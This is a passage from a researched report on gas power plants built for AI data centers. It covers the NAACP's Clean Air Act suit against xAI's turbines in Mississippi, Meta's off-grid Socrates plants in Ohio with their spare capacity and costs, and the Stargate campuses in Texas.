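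Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could join the case but could not dismiss it. Brown wrote that EPA may be a primary enforcer of the Clean Air Act, but Congress meant to let individuals sue even when federal and state governments decline to act. Four days later the government filed its own complaint in the case, asking Brown to declare that the suit "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

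On October 30 Brown denied xAI's motion to dismiss, in an opinion summarized in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). Brown agreed that Mississippi's regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but held that the view did not bind the court. Brown concluded that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal definitions that Mississippi's plan adopts. Brown also found that the NAACP had the right to sue under the act and that citizen suits are constitutional, because the plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves and so are not using the president's power.

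The constitutional part of the ruling is the most likely to face a serious challenge. The penalties go to the Treasury, not to the people who breathe the exhaust, which is why the government considers them its own concern. In 2000 the Supreme Court accepted that such penalties can still help plaintiffs, because they deter further pollution. But the Justice Department quotes a 2024 dissent by a Fifth Circuit judge who would allow citizen suits only with the consent of the authorities. Brown did not have to follow a dissent, but an appeal from Brown's decision would go to the Fifth Circuit.

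Neither October ruling decides whether xAI broke the law. The Daily Memphian's *Federal judge disagrees with Mississippi regulator, lets lawsuit against SpaceX proceed* reported that Brown had found a likely violation of state air rules, which is weaker than a final judgment. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. But the central facts here are hardly in dispute, since the turbines are there and have no permit. xAI has lost the mobile-source argument, but it can still contest how much the turbines pollute and ask for lower penalties because it relied on the state's letter.

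The injunction is also undecided. Brown scheduled a hearing on it for August 24, but news coverage through early November reported no ruling, and the turbines were still running.

The case matters to other developers because trailer-mounted turbines are among the quickest kinds of bridge power to install. A district judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and this one interprets Mississippi's plan, but the federal definitions behind it apply nationwide. A developer wanting to use the same exemption in another state would now have to persuade investors that a judge there would read those definitions differently.

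### Emissions and health

The NAACP's case on pollution rests mainly on potential to emit, the amount that the turbines would release in a year at full output. Its engineering expert calculated that the 27 turbines on site at the end of 2025 could emit 1,733 tons of NOx, 588 tons of carbon monoxide and 182 tons of fine particles a year. For 33 turbines, the NOx figure rose to 2,508 tons, ten times the threshold for a major source. The six added turbines account for 775 tons of that, about twice as much per turbine as the first 27. By November 2026, with more turbines on site, the alleged total was over 5,000 tons of NOx and 47 tons of formaldehyde, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

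The permanent plant offers a useful comparison because it will stand on the same land. Its 41 turbines should emit about 425 tons of NOx a year, less than a quarter as much as the first 27 temporary ones, although they will have more than twice the capacity. Per megawatt, the comparison is:

Temporary turbines: 1,733 tons ÷ 495 MW = 3.5 tons per MW

Permanent turbines: 425 tons ÷ 1,200 MW = 0.35 tons per MW

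Pollution controls would roughly explain the tenfold difference, since EPA reported in 2019 that operators often design SCR systems to remove more than 90% of NOx. According to the NAACP's expert, only the 14 smallest of the 33 turbines on site in April had suitable controls. Most of the extra pollution therefore comes from running large turbines without equipment that Shelby County requires across the state line.

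xAI would reach the plant's potential emissions only if every turbine ran at full output all year, which a plant with spare machines will not do. The NAACP's lawyers call the plant by far the largest industrial source of NOx in the Memphis area, but they compare its potential emissions with the next-largest source's actual emissions of 743 tons. The 27 turbines would have had to emit about 43% of their potential to match that. The comparison does not prove that they did, but they quite likely did, since data centers run around the clock.

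Evan Simon of the news organization Floodlight filmed the plant with a thermal camera on a drone nearly two weeks after EPA published its rule, and the footage shows unpermitted turbines running. A thermal camera detects hot exhaust, which is good evidence that a turbine is on, but it can't measure how much NOx or formaldehyde the exhaust contains. A single flight also covers only a short period.

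The modeling in the court record comes from xAI's side. Consultants for MZX estimated that pollution from the permanent plant would exceed "significant impact levels" as far as 20 kilometers from the stacks. Regulators screen new plants using these levels, which are much stricter than the federal limits on outdoor air pollution. A plant that exceeds them needs closer review but does not necessarily push pollution above the federal limits, and Mississippi approved this one.

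The NAACP argues that the temporary turbines must have a greater effect because they emit at least four times as much. That is a reasonable inference, but how far the pollution travels and how concentrated it is won't simply scale with tonnage, because both also depend on stack height, exhaust temperature and speed, and the weather. To determine how much the temporary turbines have changed the air, researchers would have to model those turbines specifically or compare upwind and downwind measurements from before and after they started.

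The health effects of these pollutants are well established. Nitrogen dioxide, one of the main components of NOx, irritates the airways, and long exposure is associated with heart and lung disease. NOx also reacts with other chemicals in the air to form fine particles and ozone. Ozone, which causes asthma attacks, takes time and sunlight to form, so ozone levels may rise miles downwind of the plant, mostly in summer. Carbon monoxide reduces the oxygen that blood carries to the heart and brain, and formaldehyde can cause cancer.

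Of these pollutants, fine particles are the hardest to dismiss in small amounts. A federal court in Missouri found in a 2019 power plant case that no level of exposure is safe and that any increase raises the risk of death. The added risk to one household may be slight, but tens of thousands of people live, work or study near the Southaven plant. The nearest homes are half a mile away, and an elementary school is within a mile. Children, older people and those with heart or lung disease face the greatest risk.

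The air was already poor by some measures. The American Lung Association gave both DeSoto County, where Southaven is, and Shelby County an F for ozone in 2026. These grades reflect the number of high-ozone days and have no legal consequences for a new plant. DeSoto County officially meets the federal air quality standards, so the NAACP relies on the permit rules for areas that meet them.

Neighbors have described in court filings how the plant has affected them. A nurse who lived less than a mile away wore earplugs at night because of the noise, and later moved. A couple who both have heart conditions and have survived cancer fear the plant's effect on their health. These statements help show that the NAACP's members have a stake in the case, but they are not evidence that the turbines have made anyone ill. The NAACP's lawyers speak mostly of increased risk. Residents have brought a separate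 class action over the noise. xAI and SpaceX have asked the court to dismiss several of its claims, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

### The case for letting the turbines run

Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wrote in a letter to the court that xAI was investing $20 billion in data centers in the state, which would create thousands of jobs, and that shutting down the turbines would cause "immediate and substantial disruption" to the state's economy. He also argued that the project would keep electricity rates from rising for other customers. That argument has some logic, since a company that generates its own power does not immediately need the utility to build more. However, no speaker supported the permanent plant at the state's public hearing in February 2026, according to *Primary documents*, which cites Mississippi Today.

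The economic argument applies more to the permanent plant than to the turbines in the lawsuit. The injunction would stop only the turbines without permits, and xAI could keep building the 41 that have one. If those start running in early 2027 as planned, an injunction granted in late 2026 would reduce the power supply for only months. That could still be very expensive for Colossus 2, and it would also disrupt the military's use of Grok if no other data center could take over the work.

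The turbines could also provide the same benefits with pollution controls. Some of the temporary turbines already have them, as do the 15 in Memphis, and a permit would have required them on the rest. xAI saved time by not waiting for a permit. The permanent plant's review took less than seven months, so a similar review for the temporary turbines would probably have delayed the first 18 until the spring of 2026.

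An injunction would help the neighbors less as the permanent plant nears completion, because xAI plans to retire the temporary turbines anyway. Penalties would still be possible because they cover past violations. But by then the turbines may have powered Colossus 2 for more than a year, and unless the penalties are very large, other developers could conclude that installing turbines before getting permits is worth the cost.

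## Meta in Ohio: the machines, the spares and the price

In New Albany, Ohio, a suburb of Columbus, Meta took a more conventional route than xAI. The pipeline company Williams obtained state approval before building two 200 MW gas plants that supply only Meta's data centers and have no connection to the grid. Each plant has 30 machines, with a combined capacity about 1.5 times the load they serve. The electricity costs nearly twice as much as grid power, according to a rough estimate from Williams's figures. Spare machines, inefficient turbines and a short contract explain most of the difference.

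### Two plants for one customer

Meta broke ground on its first New Albany data center in 2017, and other buildings on the campus use grid power. The local utility, AEP Ohio, ended a two-year freeze on new data centers in July 2025, after Williams had started work on the first private plant, Socrates South. The Ohio Power Siting Board, which licenses power plants, approved Socrates South on June 9, 2025, according to Power Magazine's *New 200-MW Gas-Fired Plant in Ohio Will Power Meta Data Center*. The board approved its twin, Socrates North, in September. The timing suggests that the freeze led Meta to use private plants, but Meta was also planning a campus of more than 1 GW, called Prometheus, and might have wanted its own plants anyway.

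Gas was also nearby. Presnal of Williams told S&P Global that a pipeline of roughly 20 miles would link the plants to two interstate gas lines. By June 2026 the siting board had approved five off-grid gas plants in New Albany, three for Meta and two for EdgeConneX, according to Farm and Dairy's *Ohio Power Siting Board approves fifth natural gas power plant*. Together they total 986 MW, and two more proposals would nearly double that. One of those would need its own 24-mile pipeline, so a developer may still have to build a long pipeline even when gas is nearby.

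Williams owns and runs the Socrates plants and sells the power to Meta under a ten-year, fixed-price contract. The original investment was $1.6 billion for the plants and their gas pipelines, according to MarketBeat's *Williams Companies Q1 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. In late 2025 Williams announced an increase, which Zacks put at roughly $400 million and described as an expansion of the project's scope. That would bring the total to about $2.0 billion. Meta has an option to extend the contract, but Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)* suggests that Meta will probably connect the buildings to the grid when the contract ends, as it has done with the rest of the campus.

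On August 3, 2026, Williams (2026) reported that it had finished the first phase of Socrates on time and within budget, and that the second phase was due in the fourth quarter. By early November, its chief executive, Chad Zamarin, was calling Socrates "fully online ahead of schedule", according to *Williams Companies Stock Soars on AI Power Demand* (Thoelcke, 2026).

Thoelcke adds that a project called Plato North was due to start by mid-November. Global Energy Monitor's *Socrates South Power Generation Project* lists "Plato South" as another name for Socrates South, so Plato North may be Socrates North. If so, the second plant was still a week or two from opening when Zamarin called the project complete. Either way, Williams roughly met the target it set in 2025 of finishing in the second half of 2026.

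### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

Half of the machines at each Socrates plant are gas turbines. A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and drives the hot exhaust through rows of blades, which turn a shaft connected to a generator. Twelve of the 15 come from Solar Turbines, a subsidiary of Caterpillar, and three from Siemens Energy. All 15 are industrial turbines, designed from the start for use on the ground. They run cooler than other turbines and cost less to service, but they use more fuel and take about 20 minutes to go from cold to full output.

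The other 15 machines are Caterpillar reciprocating engines of about 3 MW each, which use pistons like a car engine but are much larger. Reciprocating engines can reach full output within ten minutes, and they are more efficient than turbines when running at 50–80% of capacity. Engines like those at Socrates are "high-speed", turning at 1,500 to 1,800 revolutions a minute. Medium-speed engines turn about half as fast, need less maintenance and produce up to 20 MW, but they are far heavier. One 11 MW model is more than 45 feet long.

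Socrates has no aeroderivative turbines, which are jet engines adapted to drive a generator. They produce a lot of power for their size because jet engines have to be light enough to fly. They start almost as quickly as the fastest-starting engines, so utilities have long used them to cover sudden shortages on the grid. The two most common models, both from GE Vernova, produce about 34 MW and 57 MW.

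A fuel cell makes electricity from gas without burning it. Oxygen from the air passes through a ceramic layer as charged particles and combines with hydrogen from the gas, producing electricity, water and carbon dioxide. Bloom Energy, which has nearly all the orders, sells them in units of about a third of a megawatt. Fuel cells emit so little other pollution that air permits are easier to get. But they cost about twice as much as turbines, and the parts that make the electricity last only five or six years.

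Combined-cycle plants are the most efficient way to use gas turbines. They boil water with a turbine's exhaust and run a second turbine on the steam, which gets 50–80% more electricity out of the same gas. They are slow to build because welders and boilermakers have to assemble the high-pressure steam equipment on site, and the United States has only 10,200 boilermakers. Presnal thinks very large sites will probably need combined-cycle plants eventually, but that these plants make little sense for a project that grows in small steps.

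The table compares the main types. The costs, installation times and most of the delivery times come from Pandey and colleagues (December 2025). Holbrook and colleagues updated the unit sizes and the availability of turbines in September 2026.

| Type | Size of one unit | All-in cost per kW (December 2025) | Delivery time | Installation | Heat rate (Btu per kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months in December 2025; first open slots after 2030 by September 2026 | Weeks for small models | About 9,800–11,700 |
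| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–115 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months in December 2025; first open slots after 2030 by September 2026 | 2–4 weeks | About 9,800–11,700 |
| High-speed engine | 0.5–4.5 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Weeks if truck-mounted | About 8,600 |
| Medium-speed engine | 5–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Up to 10 months | About 8,600 |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | – | Weeks | 6,000–7,000 |
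| Combined-cycle plant with large turbines | About 400 MW per gas turbine | – | First open slots after 2030 | 24–30 months | 6,000–7,000 |

Heat rate is the fuel needed for each kilowatt-hour, so lower is better. The turbine figures are calculated by adding 50–80% to a combined-cycle plant's 6,500 Btu, to account for the lack of a steam turbine. The engine figures are calculated from a gas contract of 150 million cubic feet a day, which Holbrook and colleagues estimate would run about 750 MW of engines at the planned Nexus Hubbard campus. Individual models vary, and all of them burn more gas per kilowatt-hour at low output.

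Whole projects now cost much more than the machines in the table. On December 2, 2026, Williams (2026) put its investment in private power at about $17 billion for just over 5 GW, or up to $3,400 per kilowatt. That figure includes pipelines and other equipment that the table leaves out, and prices have probably risen since the end of 2025. The table's installation times are also for single machines. A crew can set up a small turbine in weeks, but the first phase of Socrates took about a year from the start of construction.

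Many buyers choose machines by delivery date. Pandey and colleagues found that manufacturers that could still take orders tended to win contracts regardless of most other specifications. The mix of machines at Socrates fits that pattern. A plant with four models needs four sets of spare parts and four maintenance schedules, and few engineers would choose that arrangement if they could get enough of one model in time.

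### How many spares a 200 MW plant needs

The US grid delivers power 99.93% of the time on average, with about six hours of outages a year. A private plant has difficulty matching that because every machine sometimes stops for maintenance or fails. If a data center needed the full output of 12 turbines and each worked 95% of the time, all 12 would be working at once only 54% of the time (0.95 to the 12th power).

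Manufacturers therefore recommend at least an "N+1" design, in which N is the capacity the site needs and the plant can lose one machine without losing output. An "N+1+1" design has another spare, so that the plant can survive a failure while a second machine is down for maintenance. Pandey and colleagues classify Socrates South as N+1+1. Its capacity is:

Turbines: (3 × 23 MW) + (9 × 16.5 MW) + (3 × 14.3 MW) = 260 MW

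Engines: 15 × 3.1 MW = 46 MW

Total: about 306 MW, to deliver 200 MW

The next table removes the turbines one at a time, starting with the largest.

| Turbines out of action | Turbine capacity left | Engines needed to reach 200 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 MW | 0 |
| 1 | 237 MW | 0 |
| 2 | 214 MW | 0 |
| 3 | 191 MW | 3 |
| 4 | 175 MW | 9 |
| 5 | 158 MW | 14 |
| 6 | 142 MW | More than the plant has |

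In theory the plant can lose its two largest turbines without using any engines. But operators do not keep every turbine running, and a cold turbine takes about 20 minutes to reach full output. Suppose they run the 12 Solar turbines at 92% of capacity, which gives 200 MW, and leave the three Siemens turbines off. If one of the largest turbines fails, the other 11 can increase their output to about 194 MW, and two engines supply the rest. If two fail, the other ten can produce about 171 MW, and ten engines supply the remaining 29 MW.

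The engines may need several minutes to start, so batteries have to supply power until then. Cleanview estimates from satellite images that each plant has about 86 MW of battery storage, roughly twice the output that would be lost if two turbines failed. After about 20 minutes, the Siemens turbines can take over and the engines can shut down.

If each of the 15 turbines works 95% of the time and they fail independently, more than four would be out at once for about five hours a year, which is close to the grid's record. On the figures above, the plant can lose five and still supply enough power. But those figures use the nameplate capacity of 306 MW. According to permit documents that Cleanview examined, each plant can produce up to 258 MW at design atmospheric conditions. Turbines produce less in hot weather because hot air is thinner. At 258 MW, losing the two largest turbines would leave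 about 213 MW with every engine running, and losing the third as well would leave too little.

The assumption that the machines fail independently is also optimistic, because a break in the gas supply or a fault in the control system could stop them all at once. Adding turbines would not protect against either problem.

Smaller machines should need less spare capacity, because each failure removes less of the total. Pandey and colleagues describe two other designs for a 200 MW load, one with 26 engines of 11 MW and one with nine aeroderivative turbines of 30 MW. The engine design has more spare capacity, 43% against 35%, partly because 23 of the engines run at only about 80% of capacity to reduce wear. The other three are kept for maintenance or emergencies. The turbines burn gas most efficiently near full output, so seven run at about 95% and two are kept in reserve. A developer who used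 a single large turbine would need a second one just as large to cover a failure.

Williams seems to plan for less spare capacity at its newer sites. The siting board approved a third plant for Meta, Socrates the Younger, at 250 MW, while Argus Media's *Williams to supply gas, power to meet Ohio demand* (2026) gives its generating capacity as 340 MW. In May 2026 Williams announced 682 MW of installed capacity for Neo, another New Albany plant listed at 500 MW in its siting case. At both plants the larger figure is 36% above the smaller one. The difference is probably spare machines. If so, Williams has settled on a ratio well below the 53% at Socrates South.

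These spares cannot supply other customers while the plants are off the grid. Pete DiSanto of Enchanted Rock, a company that sells small gas generators, told Power Magazine that isolated plants miss an opportunity to support the grid when demand is highest. His point is sound, though his company would benefit if private plants supported the grid. The two Socrates plants together have around 200 MW of spare nameplate capacity, and the region's grid operator expects a shortage. Presnal also said that connecting private plants to the grid later is an important part of Williams's long-term strategy.

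### The turbine shortage

Until recently, turbine makers took orders an average of about 20 months before shipment. In December 2025 the three largest, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power, were taking orders for 2028 and 2029. By September 2026 the first open slots were after 2030. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for equipment to power AI data centers behind the meter, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. Data center developers also compete with utilities for the same turbines.

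Blades are the main bottleneck. They spin at high speed in very hot gas, so manufacturers cast them from special nickel alloys, often as single crystals, which have no internal boundaries where cracks can start. Four companies make most of the Western supply, along with blades for civilian and military jet engines. They lost business in the last turbine slump, just as the pandemic cut aircraft orders, and could lose heavily again if they expanded for an AI boom that ended.

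The large turbine makers are cautious for the same reason. GE Vernova plans to make 24 GW a year, roughly its output of a decade ago, without enlarging its factories. Siemens Energy plans to grow from about 20 GW a year to more than 30 GW by 2028–30, but is putting more emphasis on higher prices and service contracts. Both companies profit from the shortage without taking much risk. If they expanded faster, they would sell more turbines but could end up with idle factories, as they did after the boom of the early 2000s.

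Companies that reserved turbines early can also profit. Holbrook and colleagues describe a resale market in which buyers pay extra for an earlier delivery slot. In one public deal, the price was 16% above the original fixed price, or 46% with all costs included. Some sellers had ordered turbines from GE Vernova and Siemens without a data center to use them, so even a count limited to firm orders would include some speculation on the turbines themselves.

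Developers with reserved equipment can offer customers earlier dates. By the end of June 2026, Williams had paid $777 million for equipment with long delivery times, and it expects to be reimbursed. In December it promised a new customer in Texas first power by the end of 2028, about two years before anyone ordering a turbine today could expect delivery. Williams has not named the machines it will use there, so it may also be avoiding the queue for turbines by using engines.

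Many other buyers have switched to engines. Parts of an engine run at 600–700°C, which is cool enough for most of the engine to be made of ordinary iron, steel and aluminum. Utilities also buy fewer engines, which leaves more for data centers. Caterpillar is nearly tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level, and INNIO, which makes the Jenbacher brand, plans to increase its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. The drawback is the number of machines. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a 2 GW plant would need 500 small engines. If each needs a minor service every 2,000 hours, the staff would have to service about 42 a week.

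The shortage has also created an opening for companies that had little to do with power for data centers. SemiAnalysis counted 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centers, up from 12 a year earlier. Wärtsilä, a Finnish maker of ship engines, had 800 MW of US data center contracts by the end of 2025. Its factories can build the same engines for cruise ships or generators, but the company has expanded only slowly, partly to protect its relationships with shipping customers. Enchanted Rock builds half-megawatt generators around a 21.9-liter V12 derived from a truck engine, and has signed deals of 300–500 MW each with Meta and the AI company Anthropic.

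ProEnergy avoids part of the manufacturing bottleneck by rebuilding the cores of old Boeing 747 engines as generators that closely match GE Vernova's 57 MW aeroderivative model. Used industrial turbines can also arrive in less than a year. Both sources are limited by the number of old machines that owners are willing to sell.

Boom Supersonic is the least proven of the new suppliers. It is developing a supersonic passenger jet and plans to fund it partly by selling a 42 MW turbine based on the aircraft's engine. Crusoe, which builds data centers for AI companies, ordered 1.2 GW. Boom aimed to make 200 MW in 2027 and 1 GW in 2028, but it was still testing the engine at the end of 2025. The order works out at about $1,000 per kilowatt, compared with $1,700–2,000 for other aeroderivatives, but that price covers only the hardware. Boom makes its own blades but buys the metal from outside suppliers,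 so it may run into the same shortages as other turbine makers.

More turbines would not remove every delay, because a private plant also needs transformers and switchgear, which data centers and utilities are trying to buy too. A developer who leaves the grid queue to avoid a transformer delay may still face one.

### What the electricity costs

Williams's statements to investors allow a rough estimate of what Meta pays. The company told them that it expected a "build multiple" of five for Socrates, meaning that the investment would be five times the yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. If that ratio also applies to the extra $400 million, the sum is:

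$2.0 billion ÷ 5 = $400 million a year

400 MW × 8,760 hours = 3.5 million MWh a year

$400 million ÷ 3.5 million MWh = $114 per MWh

Those earnings are what remains after Williams covers its running costs, so Meta must also pay for the gas, either directly or through the fixed price. At an assumed gas price of $4 per million Btu and a heat rate of 10,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour, the gas costs $42 per MWh. This brings the total to about $156 per MWh before staff and maintenance. With the original $1.6 billion investment, it would be $133. US industrial customers have lately paid around $80–90 per MWh for grid power, so $85 is a reasonable comparison.

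The spare machines make up about 35% of the plants' nameplate capacity. If they account for the same share of the investment, the price breaks down as follows:

| Part of the price | Dollars per MWh |
|---|---|
| Machines that carry the load, and the pipelines | 74 |
| Spare machines | 40 |
| Gas that a combined-cycle plant would burn (6,500 Btu per kWh) | 26 |
| Extra gas that the small turbines burn | 16 |
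| Total before staff and maintenance | 156 |

On these figures, power from Socrates costs $71 per MWh more than grid power. Spares account for $40 of that and the turbines' lower efficiency for $16. The remaining $15 is the net effect of everything else, including the cost of all-new equipment and the savings from not using transmission lines. The $40 is probably too high an estimate for the spares, because the pipelines would cost about the same without them. Grid customers pay for spare power plants too, but millions of them share the cost.

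The price of gas matters more to an off-grid site than to a grid customer. If gas rose from $4 to $6, the cost of power would rise by $21 per MWh at Socrates and $13 at a combined-cycle plant. Grid prices would rise even less in most places, because much of the grid's electricity comes from other sources. A fixed-price contract might leave Williams with that risk for ten years, but Williams would have charged for taking it.

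The estimate also assumes that Meta uses all 400 MW around the clock. If Meta used 80% of that on average and the yearly payment stayed the same, the $114 would rise to $143.

Much of the $114 per MWh is due to how quickly Williams recovers its money. At 8% interest, repaying $2.0 billion over 20 years would cost about $204 million a year, or $58 per MWh. Adding gas would bring the cost of power to about $100 per MWh, only modestly more than grid power even with all the spares. Repaying the same loan over ten years would cost $85 per MWh. At $114, Williams would earn about 15% a year before tax even if the plants were worthless when the contract ended.

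A longer contract should therefore make private power cheaper, but it has not clearly done so. Argo, a 2.5 GW Texas plant that Williams announced in December, has a 20-year contract and a build multiple "consistent with prior Williams' power projects". If that multiple is still about five, the customer will pay the same yearly rate for twice as long, which would bring Williams's return to about 19% a year. These figures are targets, and construction problems could lower the actual return. Even so, companies able to deliver power in 2028 seem able to set their own terms.

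Meta can afford the premium. At $71 per MWh, it is about $250 million a year, or 6% of the $4 billion that 400 MW of computing could earn at the low end of the cloud rental rates used in the case for opening early. When the first contract ends, Meta's payments will have covered the cost of the plants, and running them would cost little more than the $42 per MWh for gas, about half the price of grid power. But Williams will still own the plants, and unless Meta has a grid connection by then, it will have little bargaining power over the price of an extension.

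## OpenAI and Oracle in Texas: keeping a site running without the grid

Two campuses built to run Oracle's computers for OpenAI are about 20 kilometers apart in West Texas. Both belong to Stargate, a program in which OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank plan 10 GW of computing capacity. The first campus, in Abilene, opened in September 2025 and has both a grid connection and a 360 MW gas plant. The second, in Shackelford County, will have more than 500 gas engines and no grid connection. It was still under construction in late November 2026.

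Like Meta's plants in Ohio, the Shackelford plant needs spare machines, but it also has to handle sudden changes in demand, which is harder. When a data center trains an AI model, its demand can jump by hundreds of megawatts in less than a second. Hundreds of power plants share that jump on the grid, but an isolated plant has to absorb all of it.

### The turbines at Abilene

Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency miner, is building the Abilene campus. It started clearing land in June 2024 and had the first 200 MW running 15 months later, as Crusoe (2025) announced. The gas plant beside the campus has five aeroderivative turbines from GE Vernova and five industrial turbines from Solar Turbines. Crusoe finished the plant in January 2026 after 13 months of work, according to satellite images in Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*.

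The dates only loosely fit Pandey and colleagues' account of Abilene as a case of bridge power. The first phase opened four months before Crusoe finished the gas plant, and Crusoe says the site draws mainly on the grid. Lockwood, who keeps notes on large computing sites, describes the turbines simply as backup. Some turbines may have run before the plant was complete, and Cleanview thinks they may power training runs while the grid connection grows in stages. By October 2026, Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* was also calling them backup. The campus is operating, but its turbines may now run only occasionally.

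As backup, the turbines would cover only part of the site. With two of the ten out, about 288 MW remains, which is enough for the first phase but only a quarter of the planned 1.2 GW. Crusoe has ordered 29 of the GE Vernova turbines in all, totaling nearly 1 GW, but has not said where the rest will go.

Early in 2026, winter weather disrupted the site's liquid cooling and took several buildings offline for days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled*. Crusoe also reportedly had trouble running gas generators there, and VoltaGrid, which supplies Shackelford's engines, came in to help. The outages are weak evidence against on-site gas, because a better power plant would not have prevented a cooling failure.

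Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, has put the site's cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. A typical data center without its chips costs $9–11 billion per gigawatt. SemiAnalysis estimates that a private power plant costs $5 billion per gigawatt, which would explain only about half to three fifths of the difference. An OpenAI engineer blamed some of the expense on Crusoe's "fail and iterate" way of working.

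Crusoe has not kept up its early pace either. It planned to finish the third and fourth buildings in March 2026, but they were still not online in June. By then Amazon had opened more than 1 GW for Anthropic in Indiana, using grid power. The comparison is a little unfair to Crusoe because the large sites that opened in 2024 and 2025 generally secured their power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush of requests. A developer starting today could not count on doing the same.

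### The engines in Shackelford County

Vantage Data Centers is building the Shackelford campus, also called Frontier, and VoltaGrid will build and operate its power plant. Ten buildings will hold 1.4 GW of computing equipment. Power Magazine reports that Oracle turned to on-site gas for its West Texas campus with Vantage to avoid an estimated five-to-seven-year wait for a grid connection. Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier* found no public plan to connect the site to the grid later.

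The plant's reported size varies by document. In October 2025, Oracle agreed to buy 2.3 GW of gas power from VoltaGrid for its Texas data centers. The engine maker INNIO is supplying 92 "power racks" of 25 MW each, its largest order ever. VoltaGrid's first air permit for Shackelford covered 210 engines and 709 MW. On November 19, 2026, Texas replaced it with a permit for 620 engines and 2,582 MW, according to Thomas's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (2026). The permit sets an upper limit, so VoltaGrid may install fewer engines.

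Estimates of the opening date vary widely. Vantage and Oracle aimed to open the first building in the second half of 2026, and in September Holbrook and colleagues expected operations to start "imminently". Cleanview, using Crusoe's pace at Abilene as a guide, expected first power between late 2026 and the second quarter of 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) gives August 2027 for the first building and November 2028 for the tenth. Epoch AI calculated these dates by adding six months for installing and testing equipment to the completion dates that the builders filed with the state.

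The first building's filed completion date is February 15, 2027, so to open in 2026 the builders would have to finish ahead of schedule or switch on part of a building early. Thomas wrote on November 20 that construction was well underway but did not report any engines running, so an opening is more likely in the first half of 2027 than in December 2026. The first permit did not prevent an earlier opening, since 709 MW of engines could support about three of the ten buildings.

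### Why 1.4 GW of computing needs 2.3 GW of engines

The 1.4 GW figure covers only the computers. Chips turn almost all of their electricity into heat, and the pumps, fans and chillers that remove it need power too. Engineers measure this with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by the power its computers use. Pandey and colleagues say that Texas sites typically provide for a peak PUE of 1.4 to 1.5, mostly because of cooling. On the hottest days, the load is then:

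1.4 GW × 1.4 to 1.5 = 1.96 to 2.1 GW

Spare engines add another 10–17%:

1.96 GW × 1.17 = 2.29 GW

2.1 GW × 1.10 = 2.31 GW

Either way, the total is about 2.3 GW, and most of the apparent excess is for hot weather. The site needs far less cooling on a cool night, so many engines can be shut off or serviced then. The larger fleet in the November permit would raise the share of spare capacity to about 23–32%.

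Spares make up a much smaller share here than at Socrates South because each engine supplies only about 0.2% of the output. Suppose the fleet has 541 engines of 4.25 MW, for a total of 2.3 GW. A load of 2.1 GW needs 494 of them, so 47 can be out of service. If each engine works 95% of the time and they fail independently, about 27 will be out on average. More than 47 will be out for only about an hour a year, and this would matter only on a very hot day.

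A fault that stops every engine is the greater danger. In July 2026, all eight turbines at Vantage's off-grid site in Virginia stopped at the same time, and the site ran on diesel generators for about 24 hours. Shackelford's permit includes 20 diesel generators, but these are for restarting the plant when nothing on the site has power (a "black start"). They could produce about 30 MW in total, little more than 1% of the engines' capacity.

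The backup engines at Shackelford will also burn gas, so an interruption in the gas supply could stop both them and the main engines. Adding another fifty engines would improve reliability less than the defenses Holbrook and colleagues list, which include a second pipeline, stored liquefied gas and machines that can burn another fuel.

Hundreds of engines also need a large maintenance crew. If all 620 permitted engines ran 8,000 hours a year and needed minor service every 2,000 hours, the crew would do almost seven services a day. Caterpillar's schedule for its own engines also includes a top-end overhaul, which covers the cylinder heads, every 20,000 hours. On a similar schedule, Shackelford would need about five of these overhauls a week. The actual numbers should be lower because the spare engines will not run all the time.

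INNIO's engines need a major overhaul after 60,000 or 80,000 hours of operation, or roughly every 7.5 to 10 years. If VoltaGrid starts most of the engines within a year or two of each other, their overhauls will also come due close together. It can spread out the work by running some engines for more hours than others from the beginning.

Finding the staff may be difficult. VoltaGrid (2025) said the Oracle deal would create more than 350 jobs in Texas. Latitude Media has heard of data center developers calling large power companies for help with broken turbines because they have no maintenance experts. VoltaGrid is better prepared, since running generators is its business, but it has never run 500 engines at one site.

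### How AI training strains a power plant

During training, a very large number of chips work on the same model in step. They calculate at full power, then many wait while they exchange results before all starting again, so demand for power rises and falls with each cycle. Shannon Miller, whose company Mainspring Energy works on isolated power systems, told Bloomberg that half the load of a 1 GW data center can drop away and return every few seconds. Almost all of the more than three dozen power specialists Bloomberg interviewed said that the physical strain was evident (Malik (2026), in *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*).

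When demand rises, a gas generator takes a moment to burn more fuel. Until it does, the extra electricity comes from the energy of its spinning parts, which slow down. US generators produce alternating current at 60 cycles a second (60 Hz), and the frequency drops as they slow. The engine's control system then adds fuel to bring the speed back up. If the frequency strays too far from 60 Hz before then, protective equipment disconnects machines and the site may lose power.

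Engineers call this resistance to changes in speed inertia. More inertia gives the controls more time to react. The initial rate at which the frequency falls is:

60 Hz × sudden increase in load ÷ (2 × energy stored in the spinning machines)

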